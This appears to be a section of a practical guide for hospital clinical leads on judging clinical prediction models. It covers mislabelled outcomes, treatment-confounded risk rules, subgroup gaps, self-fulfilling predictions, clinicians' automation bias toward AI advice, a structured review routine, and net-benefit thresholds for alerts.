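An infection model learns from whatever someone recorded as an infection. According to *Automated Identification of Postoperative Infections to Allow Prediction and Surveillance* (van der Meijden, van Boekel and colleagues, 2024), hospital registries under-report complications by 38% to 77% compared with manual chart review.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 surgical patients get an infection. The registry lists 50 of them, mostly people who needed another operation, and misses the other 50, mostly people who recovered with antibiotic tablets. A model trained on the registry flags 40 of the listed patients and 10 of the unlisted ones. The hospital would calculate a sensitivity of 80%, but the true figure is 50%. The model would also look well calibrated if its average predicted risk were 5%, because that matches the registry's infection rate, but the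 true rate is 10%.

Hospitals already have billing codes, and Epic used them for its first sepsis model, but they can be unreliable labels because coders enter them to get the hospital paid. Software that searches the whole electronic record can also mislabel patients. In the systems that van der Meijden and colleagues reviewed, its positive predictive value ranged from 31% to 76% when judged against chart review. At the low end, more than two-thirds of the patients it labelled as infected had no infection, and a model trained on those labels would learn to repeat the mistakes.

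Most researchers avoid this by having people label the cases or by using a database that people have already labelled, as in 108 of the 116 prediction studies in the review. But chart review takes about 1.5 full-time staff for every 10,000 admissions, and reviewers disagree. Researchers also use many different definitions, which makes published scores hard to compare. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a systematic review, covers 19 studies of infection after abdominal or general surgery, with AUROCs mostly between 0.73 and 0.93. Some studies counted any infection and others only certain kinds, so a model with a higher score may have had an easier outcome to predict.

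Length of stay is a poor stand-in for need. A woman who is fit to leave a rehabilitation ward on day 10 may wait until day 22 for someone to fit a stair rail, while a man with the same disability goes home on day 10 because his daughter has moved in. A model could predict both stays correctly. A manager who read the predictions as a measure of need would conclude that the woman needed more than twice as much rehabilitation. (The same question arises with nH Predict, which a later section covers.)

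Reading the charts of patients with inconsistent records is a quick way to find unrecorded complications. Şahin and colleagues checked 16 bowel surgery patients who had long hospital stays but no recorded complication, and found that 11 had had one. All 11 complications were very mild, so correcting the records raised the total number of complications but not the number of serious ones. They did not check patients who went home on time, who may also have had unrecorded complications.

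A random sample is therefore better. In the registry example, 50 of the 950 patients with no recorded infection had one, so two people reading 100 of those charts would find about five. The lead can then correct the sensitivity or ask for a model trained on a better outcome. If the model predicts need, a better outcome could be an assessment of what the patient can do unaided, or the day staff judged the patient ready to leave.

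### When treatment makes sick patients look safe

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States built models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other people with pneumonia.

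The rule that patients with asthma are at low risk was accurate for those who received intensive care, but it would be dangerous to send someone home because of it. Suppose 20% of patients with asthma would die at home, but 8% die when treated in intensive care, and 11% of other patients die. A model that ranks asthma as low risk will then get a better AUROC on past records than one that ranks it as high risk. External validation will not expose the error if the second hospital also sends patients with asthma to intensive care.

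The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The team still chose logistic regression because, although it had also learned the asthma pattern, they could see the faulty weight and change it. They could have repaired the asthma error in the neural networks, but they could not have known what else was wrong. For instance, the networks might also have rated pregnant women as low risk because doctors treated them aggressively.

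Better methods have not removed the problem. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, analysed pneumonia records from 1989 and found that the odds of death were 20% lower in patients with a history of asthma and over 30% lower in those with a history of chest pain. The pattern appeared with every type of model they used.

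Newer data can make this error stronger. In recent intensive care records from one hospital, the risk of death rises with creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys, then falls sharply in the patients with the highest levels, who were also more likely to receive continuous dialysis. This doesn't prove that dialysis caused the fall, but that is more plausible than severe kidney failure protecting patients.

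A falls model on a rehabilitation ward could have a similar error. If the most confused patients have someone beside them all day, few of them will fall, and the model may associate severe confusion with a low risk of falling. A manager who used the score to decide who needed supervision would take supervision away from the patients it was protecting.

The clearest sign of a hidden error is a known danger that lowers the predicted risk. Another is a sudden change in predicted risk at a round number where doctors usually start treatment. Clinicians can help find less obvious errors. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019), researchers asked clinicians to rank groups of patients by risk and compared the rankings with actual death rates. One large disagreement led them to a treatment missing from the data, the use of a breathing tube. Deeply unconscious patients without a tube had a 28%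 risk of death, compared with 19% for those with one. If a vendor won't show how its model works, the lead can enter the same invented patient twice, with and without asthma, and see which way the score moves.

Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the faulty term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deletion may not be enough in a model with many inputs, because other inputs, such as an inhaler prescription, can also indicate asthma. Adding the treatment as an input can also fail. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that some factors lie between a patient's condition and the outcome, and a model has to handle these differently. The simplest safeguard is to use the score to add care but never to remove care the patient would otherwise have received.

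### When the average hides a group

Suppose 200 stroke patients have a recorded urinary infection, and 40 of them have aphasia, which makes it hard to speak or understand speech. A model flags 136 of the 160 patients without aphasia (85%) but only 20 of the 40 with it (50%). Its overall sensitivity is 78%, which would satisfy many hospitals.

One possible cause is that only 14 of the 580 patients Şahin and colleagues used to develop the model were underweight. About 11% of all their patients had a serious complication, so the underweight group probably included one or two cases, too few for any method to learn much from.

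Staff may also have tested the group less. A patient who cannot describe pain may never have a urine test, and a model may treat a missing test as a sign of low risk. In the pneumonia data, patients with no blood urea result had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors often didn't order the test for people who looked well. For someone with aphasia, a missing result may only mean that nobody understood the complaint. Under-testing also makes the model look more accurate than it is. If staff and the model both missed another 20 infections in the patients with aphasia, the true sensitivity in that group would be 20 out of 60, or 33%.

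The group may also have received worse care. If patients who needed an interpreter got less therapy in the past, fewer of them will have recovered, and a model will accurately predict a poor recovery for the next such patient. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) point out in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that withholding effective treatment because of such a prediction continues the original unfairness. Differences in care can also be less obvious. In the 1989 pneumonia records, the risk of death changed abruptly at a blood urea level of about 40 mg/dL in men but rose smoothly in women. Lengerich and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors followed a treatment threshold more strictly for men, although they inferred it from the shape of the curves.

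PERISCOPE's weak results for emergency operations at Leiden are hard to explain. The training data included 6,827 emergency operations, 15% of the total, so a shortage of examples is an unlikely cause. In the 2022–2023 test data, only 3% of operations were emergencies, while the share labelled "as soon as possible" had risen from 5% to 17%. The hospital may have changed how it classified urgency, in which case the later emergencies were a different and probably sicker group. Van der Meijden and colleagues suggest that the high infection rate among these patients may also have affected the result.

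The researchers also tested the model by age, sex and type of surgery. After local retraining, the AUROC was above 0.70 in every group large enough to test at the other two hospitals. They could not check the model's performance by race, ethnicity or income, which most European hospital records don't contain. This gap matters to a surgeon using the model before a knee replacement, because Danish research has linked socioeconomic status to infection after joint replacement.

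A lead should ask for the number of cases, sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration in each group that matters locally. If the model flags 20 of 40 infections, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 34% to 66%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the model does worse for patients with aphasia. The lead should also compare how often staff test each group.

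The remedy depends on the cause. If the group is small, data from other hospitals can help. If staff test the group too little, they can use picture charts and ask relatives about symptoms, which would help these patients even without the model. A lower alert threshold for the group finds more cases but also raises more false alarms. If the group has received worse care, retraining on the same records will only reproduce the result, and the hospital has to improve the care.

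### When a prediction makes itself true

A hypothetical model predicts whether stroke patients will walk again. It rates 100 of 200 patients as poor prospects and the other 100 as good prospects. At first everyone receives full therapy. The hospital then reduces therapy for the poor prospects.

| | Full therapy for everyone | Less therapy for poor prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prospects who walk | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
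| Good prospects who walk | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Correct predictions | 50 + 80 = 130 (65%) | 80 + 80 = 160 (80%) |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Accuracy has risen from 65% to 80% because 30 people who would have walked no longer can. A report that showed only the accuracy would make this harm look like an improvement.

The hospital also cut the wrong patients' therapy. The model predicted who would walk, but the hospital needed to know whom therapy would help. Patients with good prospects do equally well with full or reduced therapy, so if therapists were scarce, the hospital could have reduced their sessions without anyone losing the ability to walk.

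Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a similar example from cancer care, in which a hospital reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients it expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it. The example is hypothetical, but doctors do use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

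They also prove when this can happen, for a yes-or-no treatment, a yes-or-no outcome and two groups of patients. Before the hospital adopts the model, it treats everyone or no one. Afterwards it treats only one of the groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment harms neither group, giving it only to the group with the better prognosis cannot lower the AUROC. The new policy is harmful whenever the group that lost the treatment had been benefiting from it. This is true however accurate the model was beforehand, so even excellent results in external validation do not rule out harm.

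Since only one group's care changes, any change in the AUROC must come from that group. This allows van Amsterdam and colleagues to work out whether the policy did harm:

| The new policy treats only | Before the model, the hospital treated | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good prospects | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Good prospects | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
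| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The stroke example belongs in the top row. The bottom row describes many complication models, which prompt extra care for high-risk patients. If that care works, the AUROC falls, and a hospital judging by AUROC might switch off a helpful model.

In simulations, such harmful policies appeared without extreme treatment effects, and some raised the AUROC by more than 0.1. But real wards rarely meet the conditions of the proof, because therapists already give some patients more therapy than others and most scores have more than two values. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work and recommend the table only for reviewing a model that a hospital has already introduced without a proper trial.

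Calibration gives a better warning, at least at first. Suppose the model had correctly given patients with poor prospects a 50% chance of walking. After the cut, only 20% walk, so the predictions are now badly wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that changes treatment can be calibrated both before and after the change only if the change did not affect patients' outcomes. Poor calibration after launch may therefore mean that the model is doing harm, doing good or failing, so someone has to investigate the cause.

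The danger is that the hospital instead retrains the model on the new records. The model will then give patients with poor prospects a 20% chance, its calibration will look perfect again and the warning will disappear. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients with a chance of at least 10%, so these patients go without and die. The retrained model then puts their chance at 0%. Even if the artificial lung improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will not discover this.

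To catch this, a lead can track how much therapy each forecast group receives and how many of its patients walk. If both fall among patients with poor forecasts while the AUROC rises, the hospital should restore the therapy and investigate. A comparison over time can mislead, because staffing or other policies may also have changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a cluster-randomised trial, in which some wards or clinicians see the forecast, others do not, and researchers compare how many patients walk. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that this isolates the model's effect, but warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

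Another remedy is to predict each patient's outcome under each treatment, an approach called prediction under intervention. For the patients with poor prospects, the model would give a 50% chance of walking with full therapy and 20% with less, so clinicians could easily see the harm of reducing therapy. Such a model needs data from large trials, or records of everything that influenced both the therapists' choices and the patients' recovery. Few rehabilitation services have either, so for now services should not use a forecast of recovery as a reason to reduce therapy.

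### Do clinicians do any better?

Defenders of these models can reply that clinicians' own forecasts have the same faults. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* acknowledges that judgements of futility could be self-fulfilling even without AI, because patients usually die when doctors withdraw treatment as futile, which seems to prove the doctors right. Clinicians can also be wrong about groups, and in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* they appeared to overestimate how much old age raised the risk of death. Lengerich and colleagues found that the risk of death in intensive care jumped at age 80 in three datasets spanning decades. Bodies don't change that abruptly at 80, so clinicians may be treating people differently once they reach that age.

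The reply is fair but incomplete, and a model is in some ways easier to check than consultants are. A lead can test a model on a thousand invented patients, which would be impossible with them.

But clinicians disagree with one another, which offers some protection against mistaken forecasts. One therapist may consider a patient hopeless while another keeps treating them, and if the patient walks, the first therapist learns that the prognosis was wrong. When every ward applies the same model with the same cut-off, fewer patients get the treatment that could show a forecast was wrong.

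Models also learn from the results of clinicians' decisions. If therapists have long given less therapy to patients with severe strokes, a model trained on their records will predict that such patients do badly. A therapist who expects a patient to recover poorly may feel more confident when the model predicts the same, although the agreement partly reflects the profession's past choices. The therapist would learn more about that patient from two weeks of full therapy, with a walking test at the start and the end.

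## Reviewing a recommendation without deferring to it

A hospital that has clinicians review AI recommendations relies on them to notice when the software is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, makes this hard even for experts. Researchers measure it by giving clinicians some wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

### Therapists judging movement after a stroke

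In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew tested seven therapists, who averaged almost 13 years of experience, and ten laypeople. Participants watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth as if drinking, and rated the range of movement and any compensation, such as leaning. They gave their own rating first, then saw the AI's rating with an explanation and could change theirs.

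Participants rated eight videos with each of two types of explanation, and the AI was wrong about five of the eight. A feature explanation showed the three measurements that had most influenced the AI, such as how far the elbow bent, and compared the weak arm with the good one. A counterfactual explanation also showed how those measurements would have to change for the AI to give a different rating.

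Lee and Chew measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity ÷ (PPV + sensitivity)

Suppose 20 patients lean, and a therapist identifies 25 as leaning, 15 of them correctly. The PPV is 60% (15 of 25), the sensitivity is 75% (15 of 20), and the F1 score is 67 out of 100. A low PPV or a low sensitivity lowers the F1 score.

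When the AI was wrong, the therapists' F1 score fell 8.6 points below their unaided score with feature explanations and 2.8 points below it with counterfactual ones. The laypeople lost 18.0 and 14.0 points. Expertise therefore gave some protection, but therapists who had already committed to a rating still abandoned correct ones. ("Wrong" here means that the AI disagreed with one expert therapist's rating, and therapists also disagree with each other.)

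A display that makes clinicians doubt all of an AI's advice helps only if the AI is often wrong. The seven therapists made 56 decisions with each type of explanation, 35 when the AI was wrong and 21 when it was right. With counterfactual explanations, they accepted 11 fewer wrong ratings but rejected 6 more correct ones, a net gain of five correct decisions. At the same rates, with an AI that was right in 90 of 100 cases, they would avoid about 3 errors and make about 26 new ones. The rates would probably change with a more accurate AI, because people become suspicious when they keep seeing mistakes, and seven therapists are too few for a precise estimate.

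The extra text also increased the time therapists spent on each case from 49 seconds to 70. A service that reviewed 2,500 plan changes a week would need almost 15 more hours of therapist time.

Participants trusted the AI more when it gave the type of explanation that misled them more. They rated their trust at 74 out of 100 with feature explanations and 45 with counterfactual ones, although the AI was right only 37.5% of the time with both. They also rated the feature explanations as more useful and less effort to use, but were evenly split on which version they preferred. A clinical lead who chooses a display by asking staff which one they trust could easily pick the more misleading one.

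### Showing how sure the AI is

Software can also display its confidence in a rating. Lee and Tok (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Aware Task Delegation and Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*, compared two such displays in a similar stroke assessment. One gave a percentage. The other showed the patient as a dot on a map of earlier patients, with similar patients nearby, and let the user open their pictures. The analysis covered nine therapists and 18 people with little or no experience of stroke rehabilitation. Each participant judged 14 videos with each display, and the AI was correct on 10 of the 14.

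Participants made the right decision in 74.3% of cases with the map and 66.1% with the percentage. About half of that gap existed before they saw any AI output, when they were right in 71% of cases in the map condition and 67% in the percentage condition. After they saw the AI output, their accuracy rose 3 points with the map and fell 1 point with the percentage, so the map's advantage was closer to 4 points than 8.

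The therapists' accuracy fell with both displays, from 80% to 77% with the map and from 71% to 69% with the percentage. The novices' accuracy rose from 66% to 72% with the map. The AI was right about 71% of the time, so with the map its advice brought both groups' accuracy closer to its own. Before showing AI advice to experienced staff, a lead should find out whether the AI is more accurate than they are.

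A confidence percentage can also overstate the AI's accuracy. In an example from Lee and Tok's software, the AI was right in only 55% of the cases in which its confidence was above 60%. Some participants could look up figures like this for past patients before choosing which cases to leave to the AI. They accepted fewer wrong ratings than the others did, by 3.6 percentage points with the percentage display and 1.9 with the map. The difference and the groups were small, but a vendor can supply the same information cheaply.

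### Wrong advice in other specialties

Larger effects appear in other fields. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

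| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions did not come from a real product, so these figures do not predict error rates in a clinic. But clinicians may come to trust software in the same way if it performs well for its first few months on a ward.

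Clinicians can also miss errors when they approve AI-written documents. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a test in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-written replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained errors, and at least 13 physicians missed the errors in each. A physiotherapist who signs off AI-written exercise plans has a similar task, because the draft is fluent and mostly correct, and the error may be a single line or an omission.

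Asking staff whether they trust the software will not show whether they check it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study in which most participants were nurses, people reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. Accepting may have been easier than checking. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. A product that shows the patient's video or blood results beside its recommendation should therefore be safer than one that makes the clinician search for them.

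The nurse study contrasts its results with those of 223 dermatologists, who relied mostly on their own judgement and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. They were specialists judging images in their own field, which may be why they felt able to disagree.

### Do explanations, training and warnings help?

In a large early study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), 457 US hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. They were right 73.0% of the time on their own and 61.7% of the time when a deliberately biased model advised them. Explanations that highlighted parts of the chest X-ray did not reliably help, although many designers had hoped that clinicians would spot errors if they could see the AI's reasons.

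Explanations in words may work better, depending on their form. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases with help from a large language model. Accuracy improved most when the model set out its reasoning step by step. When it listed several possible diagnoses instead, the radiologists were at greater risk of following wrong advice. A radiologist can check each step against the scan, whereas a highlighted patch shows only where the model found something. In a rehabilitation product, "the trunk moved 14 cm forward in the last five reaches" is more useful than "trunk movement: high importance" because the therapist can watch those five reaches.

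Training alone does not prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the six cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given sound advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points.

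If the other three cases were unaffected, the loss on the three with errors would be about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from good advice helping the comparison group rather than bad advice harming the other group. A physician who ignored a wrong suggestion and reasoned as well as usual could still score below a colleague who received the right answer. The trial shows that the quality of advice matters a great deal, even to trained doctors, but not how many of them would have done better with no advice.

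In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning about the reliability of AI advice. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's average accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

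That is encouraging, although the traffic light replaced much of the physicians' own checking. The researchers had planted the errors, so the other three models had a fair chance of detecting them. If all the models lack the same fact, such as a fall that nobody entered in the record, the light may stay green. The trial also tested the average accuracy and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped. A hospital could try something similar with a complication model by flagging patients for whom a second model, built on different data, predicts a very different risk.

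### Do correct predictions help?

All these experiments planted errors or chose cases where the AI was wrong. A good complication model is usually right about which patients are at higher risk, but clinicians who ignore it might gain nothing from it.

Periop ORACLE, a randomised trial at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis, tested this on current patients. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) sets out the design. Anaesthesia clinicians in a remote control room reviewed patients' records during surgery. They rated the risk of death within 30 days and of acute kidney injury within seven days on a five-point scale from very low to very high. For a random half of the reviews, they also saw the model's probabilities and the factors that contributed most to them.

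*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports results for 5,071 patients and 89 clinicians. It measures agreement with the model by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement.

| | Without the model | With the model | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
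| AUROC, death | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.013 (−0.070 to 0.097) |
| AUROC, kidney injury | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.046 (−0.003 to 0.091) |
| Agreement with the model, death | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.17) |
| Agreement with the model, kidney injury | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) |

Neither gain in AUROC was statistically significant, and Fritz and colleagues conclude that the model did not improve clinicians' performance. That conclusion is a little too strong, because both confidence intervals include 0.07, which they had chosen as the smallest worthwhile gain. The estimate for death is especially imprecise because only 98 patients died.

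Clinicians' ratings moved much closer to the model's, yet their predictions improved little, which is the more puzzling result. On past patients from the same hospital, the model had an AUROC of 0.91 for death and 0.90 for kidney injury, so someone who copied it might have expected to do much better than the clinicians' 0.79 and 0.73. *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI*, a review, attributes the result to clinicians anchoring on their own predictions. Anchoring can be only part of the explanation, because their ratings agreed with the model much more when they could see its predictions.

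The model may have been less accurate on current patients than on past ones. An earlier version, which the hospital replaced during the trial in February 2022, had scored only 0.80 for kidney injury. The rating scale also discards information, because patients with a 1% and a 3% risk of death might both be rated "low". The researchers randomised reviews rather than clinicians, so someone who learned from the model in one review could apply the lesson in the next one without it, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

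Results for DeepComp, a model that predicts complications of stomach cancer surgery, seem to show the opposite. EMJ's *AI Model Predicted Surgical Risk Before Gastric Cancer Surgery* reports that DeepComp raised surgeons' sensitivity from 47.1% to 87.9%. The model's own AUROC was 0.824 to 0.869 across nine patient groups outside the development data, and it outperformed nine established risk scores.

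Whether the surgeons' judgement improved depends on their specificity, because anyone can raise sensitivity by flagging more patients. For example, a surgeon whose ability to tell patients apart corresponds to an AUROC of 0.85 would have a specificity of about 94% at a sensitivity of 47%. This assumes that the surgeon's impressions of risk follow bell curves of equal spread in patients with and without complications. If the same surgeon became more cautious, with no gain in skill, and reached a sensitivity of 88%, specificity would fall to about 62%. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have a complication, the surgeon would find about 82 more complications and raise about 250 more false alarms.

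That trade-off might be worthwhile if the response is an extra blood test, but not if it is a cancelled operation. A lead considering DeepComp should ask what the surgeons' specificity was with and without it, and whether they were assessing patients whose outcomes they could affect or reviewing past cases on a screen.

The choice of measure could therefore explain much of the contrast with Periop ORACLE, because sensitivity changes when a clinician becomes more cautious about every patient, but the AUROC does not. The tasks also differ. Periop ORACLE covered many kinds of surgery, and an anaesthetist already knows that a major heart operation is riskier than a hernia repair. Patients having the same stomach operation are harder for a clinician to tell apart, so a model may help more.

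### The case for leaving the AI's answer alone

If a model's advice makes clinicians' decisions worse when it is wrong and barely better when it is right, a hospital might do better to use the model's ranking without review. *The Cognitive Transaction*, an article on AI in anaesthesia, notes that AI systems working alone have begun to outperform clinicians who use the same systems for advice. The evidence is early and comes mostly from controlled settings, but the reasoning is sound.

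Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 patients, and a clinician overrides it for ten of them. If the model was wrong about three of those ten, the overrides correct three errors and create seven, and the number of correct decisions falls from 90 to 86. Overrides help only if the clinician is right more often than the model about the particular patients they choose, however skilled the clinician is in general.

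This is a good argument for letting a well-tested model rank patients while clinicians focus on deciding what each one needs. The argument is much weaker when the inputs may be wrong or the patient is unusual, and controlled experiments tend to leave out such cases. A reviewer is most useful when looking for them, since repeating the model's calculation from the same data adds little.

### A review routine

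The routine below is for recommendations that a clinician must confirm, such as a lasting rise in a robot's help or a stroke patient's discharge, and not for every extra repetition. (The burden of too many alerts comes up in the next section.)

Before opening the AI's output, the clinician briefly records their own judgement, such as whether an exercise should be easier, the same or harder, or whether a risk is low, medium or high. The software has to hide its recommendation until then, because a clinician who has already seen a score at the top of the patient's record can't judge independently.

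Lee and Chew cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI if they had to decide before seeing its advice. In their own experiment, everyone decided first and many still followed wrong AI ratings. No comparison group saw the AI's advice straight away, so the experiment cannot show how much deciding first helped. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that a hospital can see how often advice turns a right answer into a wrong one. The hospital will also need those records later to analyse overrides and watch for loss of skill.

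A recommendation depends on its inputs, so clinicians need to check those too. The same review describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 people used an AI tool while scanning the same five patients' thyroid glands. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who did the scan. The software and patients were the same each time, so the difference came from the images. The operators' decisions about biopsy were no better after they saw the AI's output (69.8% correct before and 69.2% after).

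Faulty or outdated inputs, such as limbs hidden from the camera, miscounted steps or week-old blood tests, can cause errors in both rehabilitation software and risk scores. Clinicians can't check hundreds of inputs, but they can use a feature explanation, which lists the most influential ones, to choose which to check. If it lists three measurements, the clinician can check whether those three are recent and correct. This is a better use of the list than treating it as an argument for the recommendation. None of the experiments in this section tested whether such a check catches more errors.

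**A clinician may have information the model lacks.** Suppose a model estimates a stroke patient's risk of pneumonia at 5%, and a nurse has just seen him cough after a sip of water. A 5% risk is odds of 1 to 19. If coughing like this is three times as common in patients who go on to get pneumonia as in those who don't, the odds become 3 to 19, a risk of about 14%. On a ward with an alert threshold of 10%, he would now be flagged.

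The nurse has to know whether the model already uses that information. If a failed swallowing test from the same morning is one of its inputs, the 5% already reflects the problem, and multiplying the odds by three would count it twice. A one-page list of the model's inputs, kept where staff can see it, would prevent most such mistakes. Useful facts are usually recent or hard to record, such as a new cough, a bereavement, pain that the patient plays down, or a daughter who has moved out. A general feeling that the score is too high is weaker grounds for a change. This step is untested. The multiplier of three is invented, and clinicians rarely have a measured one, so they will usually have to estimate it.

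The clinician should accept, change or reject each recommendation and give a reason that a colleague could verify, such as "Rejected: leaned in eight of the last ten reaches" rather than "clinical judgement". Changing a recommendation is often better than rejecting it, for example by allowing half the proposed increase and looking again in two days. An acceptance needs a reason too, even if it is only "agrees with my rating; video checked". Otherwise accepting takes one click while rejecting takes a minute, which encourages the bias the routine is meant to reduce.

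Sometimes the clinician and the software disagree, and neither the inputs nor the patient's circumstances explain why. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends a "diagnostic time-out" when AI output conflicts with what staff find at the bedside. For an exercise plan, this could mean holding the current level until a second therapist has seen the patient. For a risk score, acting on the higher estimate usually makes sense if the response is easy and harmless, such as listening to the chest.

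The sepsis review also recommends an independent first assessment and practice with deliberately wrong recommendations. A lead can use such practice to test the whole routine, which none of these experiments did. Ten reviewers could each assess 20 past cases, with the AI wrong about six of them. Five reviewers, chosen at random, would use the routine while the others work as usual. The lead would count the wrong recommendations accepted and the right ones rejected. With 30 wrong recommendations in each group, the test could detect only a large difference, but it would show whether the reviewers catch most of the errors or, like the physicians editing replies, miss most of them.

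## Turning a risk score into care

The clinical lead has to decide in advance what staff will do when a patient has a 15% risk of infection, who will do it and how soon, because a nurse who only agrees with the score hasn't yet done anything for the patient.

### Whether an alert is worth having

An alert that prompts antibiotics needs a higher risk threshold than one that prompts a quick look at the wound, because antibiotics have side effects and encourage resistance. A lead can ask colleagues how many patients they would be willing to examine, or treat, to reach one who has the complication. If they say ten, the threshold for that action is a 10% risk.

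*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends discussing the risk threshold with clinical experts and patients, choosing it before the analysis, and considering a range because one figure rarely suits everyone. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* used thresholds from 5% to 20%. The lowest was above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5%, and the highest was below the risk at which doing nothing would be unreasonable.

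Net benefit weighs the true alerts against the false ones:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients, and p is the risk at which action becomes worthwhile. The last fraction is the weight given to each false positive. The infection model in the earlier example flagged 16 infected and 98 uninfected patients in every 1,000.

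| Action worthwhile at | Calculation | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.016 − 0.098 × 1/19 | +0.011 |
| 10% | 0.016 − 0.098 × 1/9 | +0.005 |
| 20% | 0.016 − 0.098 × 1/4 | −0.0085 |

If an action is justified at a 10% risk of infection, the alert is worth as much as finding five infections per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. If the action needs a 20% risk, the hospital would be better off without the alert. The alert has no net benefit once the required risk reaches 14%, its positive predictive value. Flagged patients have a 14% risk on average, so the alert alone can't justify an action that needs a 20% risk. The lead could raise the alert threshold so that the model flags fewer patients, with a higher average risk, and repeat the calculation.

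Acting on nobody has a net benefit of zero. *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning for post-transplant hepatocellular carcinoma* also compares its model with acting on everyone, and a lead should make the same comparison. In the infection example, acting on all 1,000 patients has a higher net benefit than the alert only if the action is worthwhile at a risk below about 0.45%, the infection rate among unflagged patients. Washing hands before touching a wound is worthwhile even at that risk, so clinicians can do it for every patient without a risk score.

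The formula counts all 16 infections as found because of the alert, although nurses would have noticed some of them anyway. If they would have found ten, the alert adds only six, and its net benefit at 10% falls from +0.005 to −0.005. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models for improving palliative and end-of-life* adjusts the calculation for routine care. A silent trial can show which patients staff find without the model's help.

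### Workload and alert fatigue

Staff would review 114 flagged patients to find 16 infections, or about seven reviews for each true case. At ten minutes a review, that is 19 hours per 1,000 patients. If nurses would have found ten of the infections anyway, it takes 19 reviews to find each additional one. *MultiCardioNet* cites evidence that seven reviews per true case is not unusual. In an older review of systems that warn of deterioration, traditional scores needed 7.1 assessments for each true case and statistical models needed 4.9.

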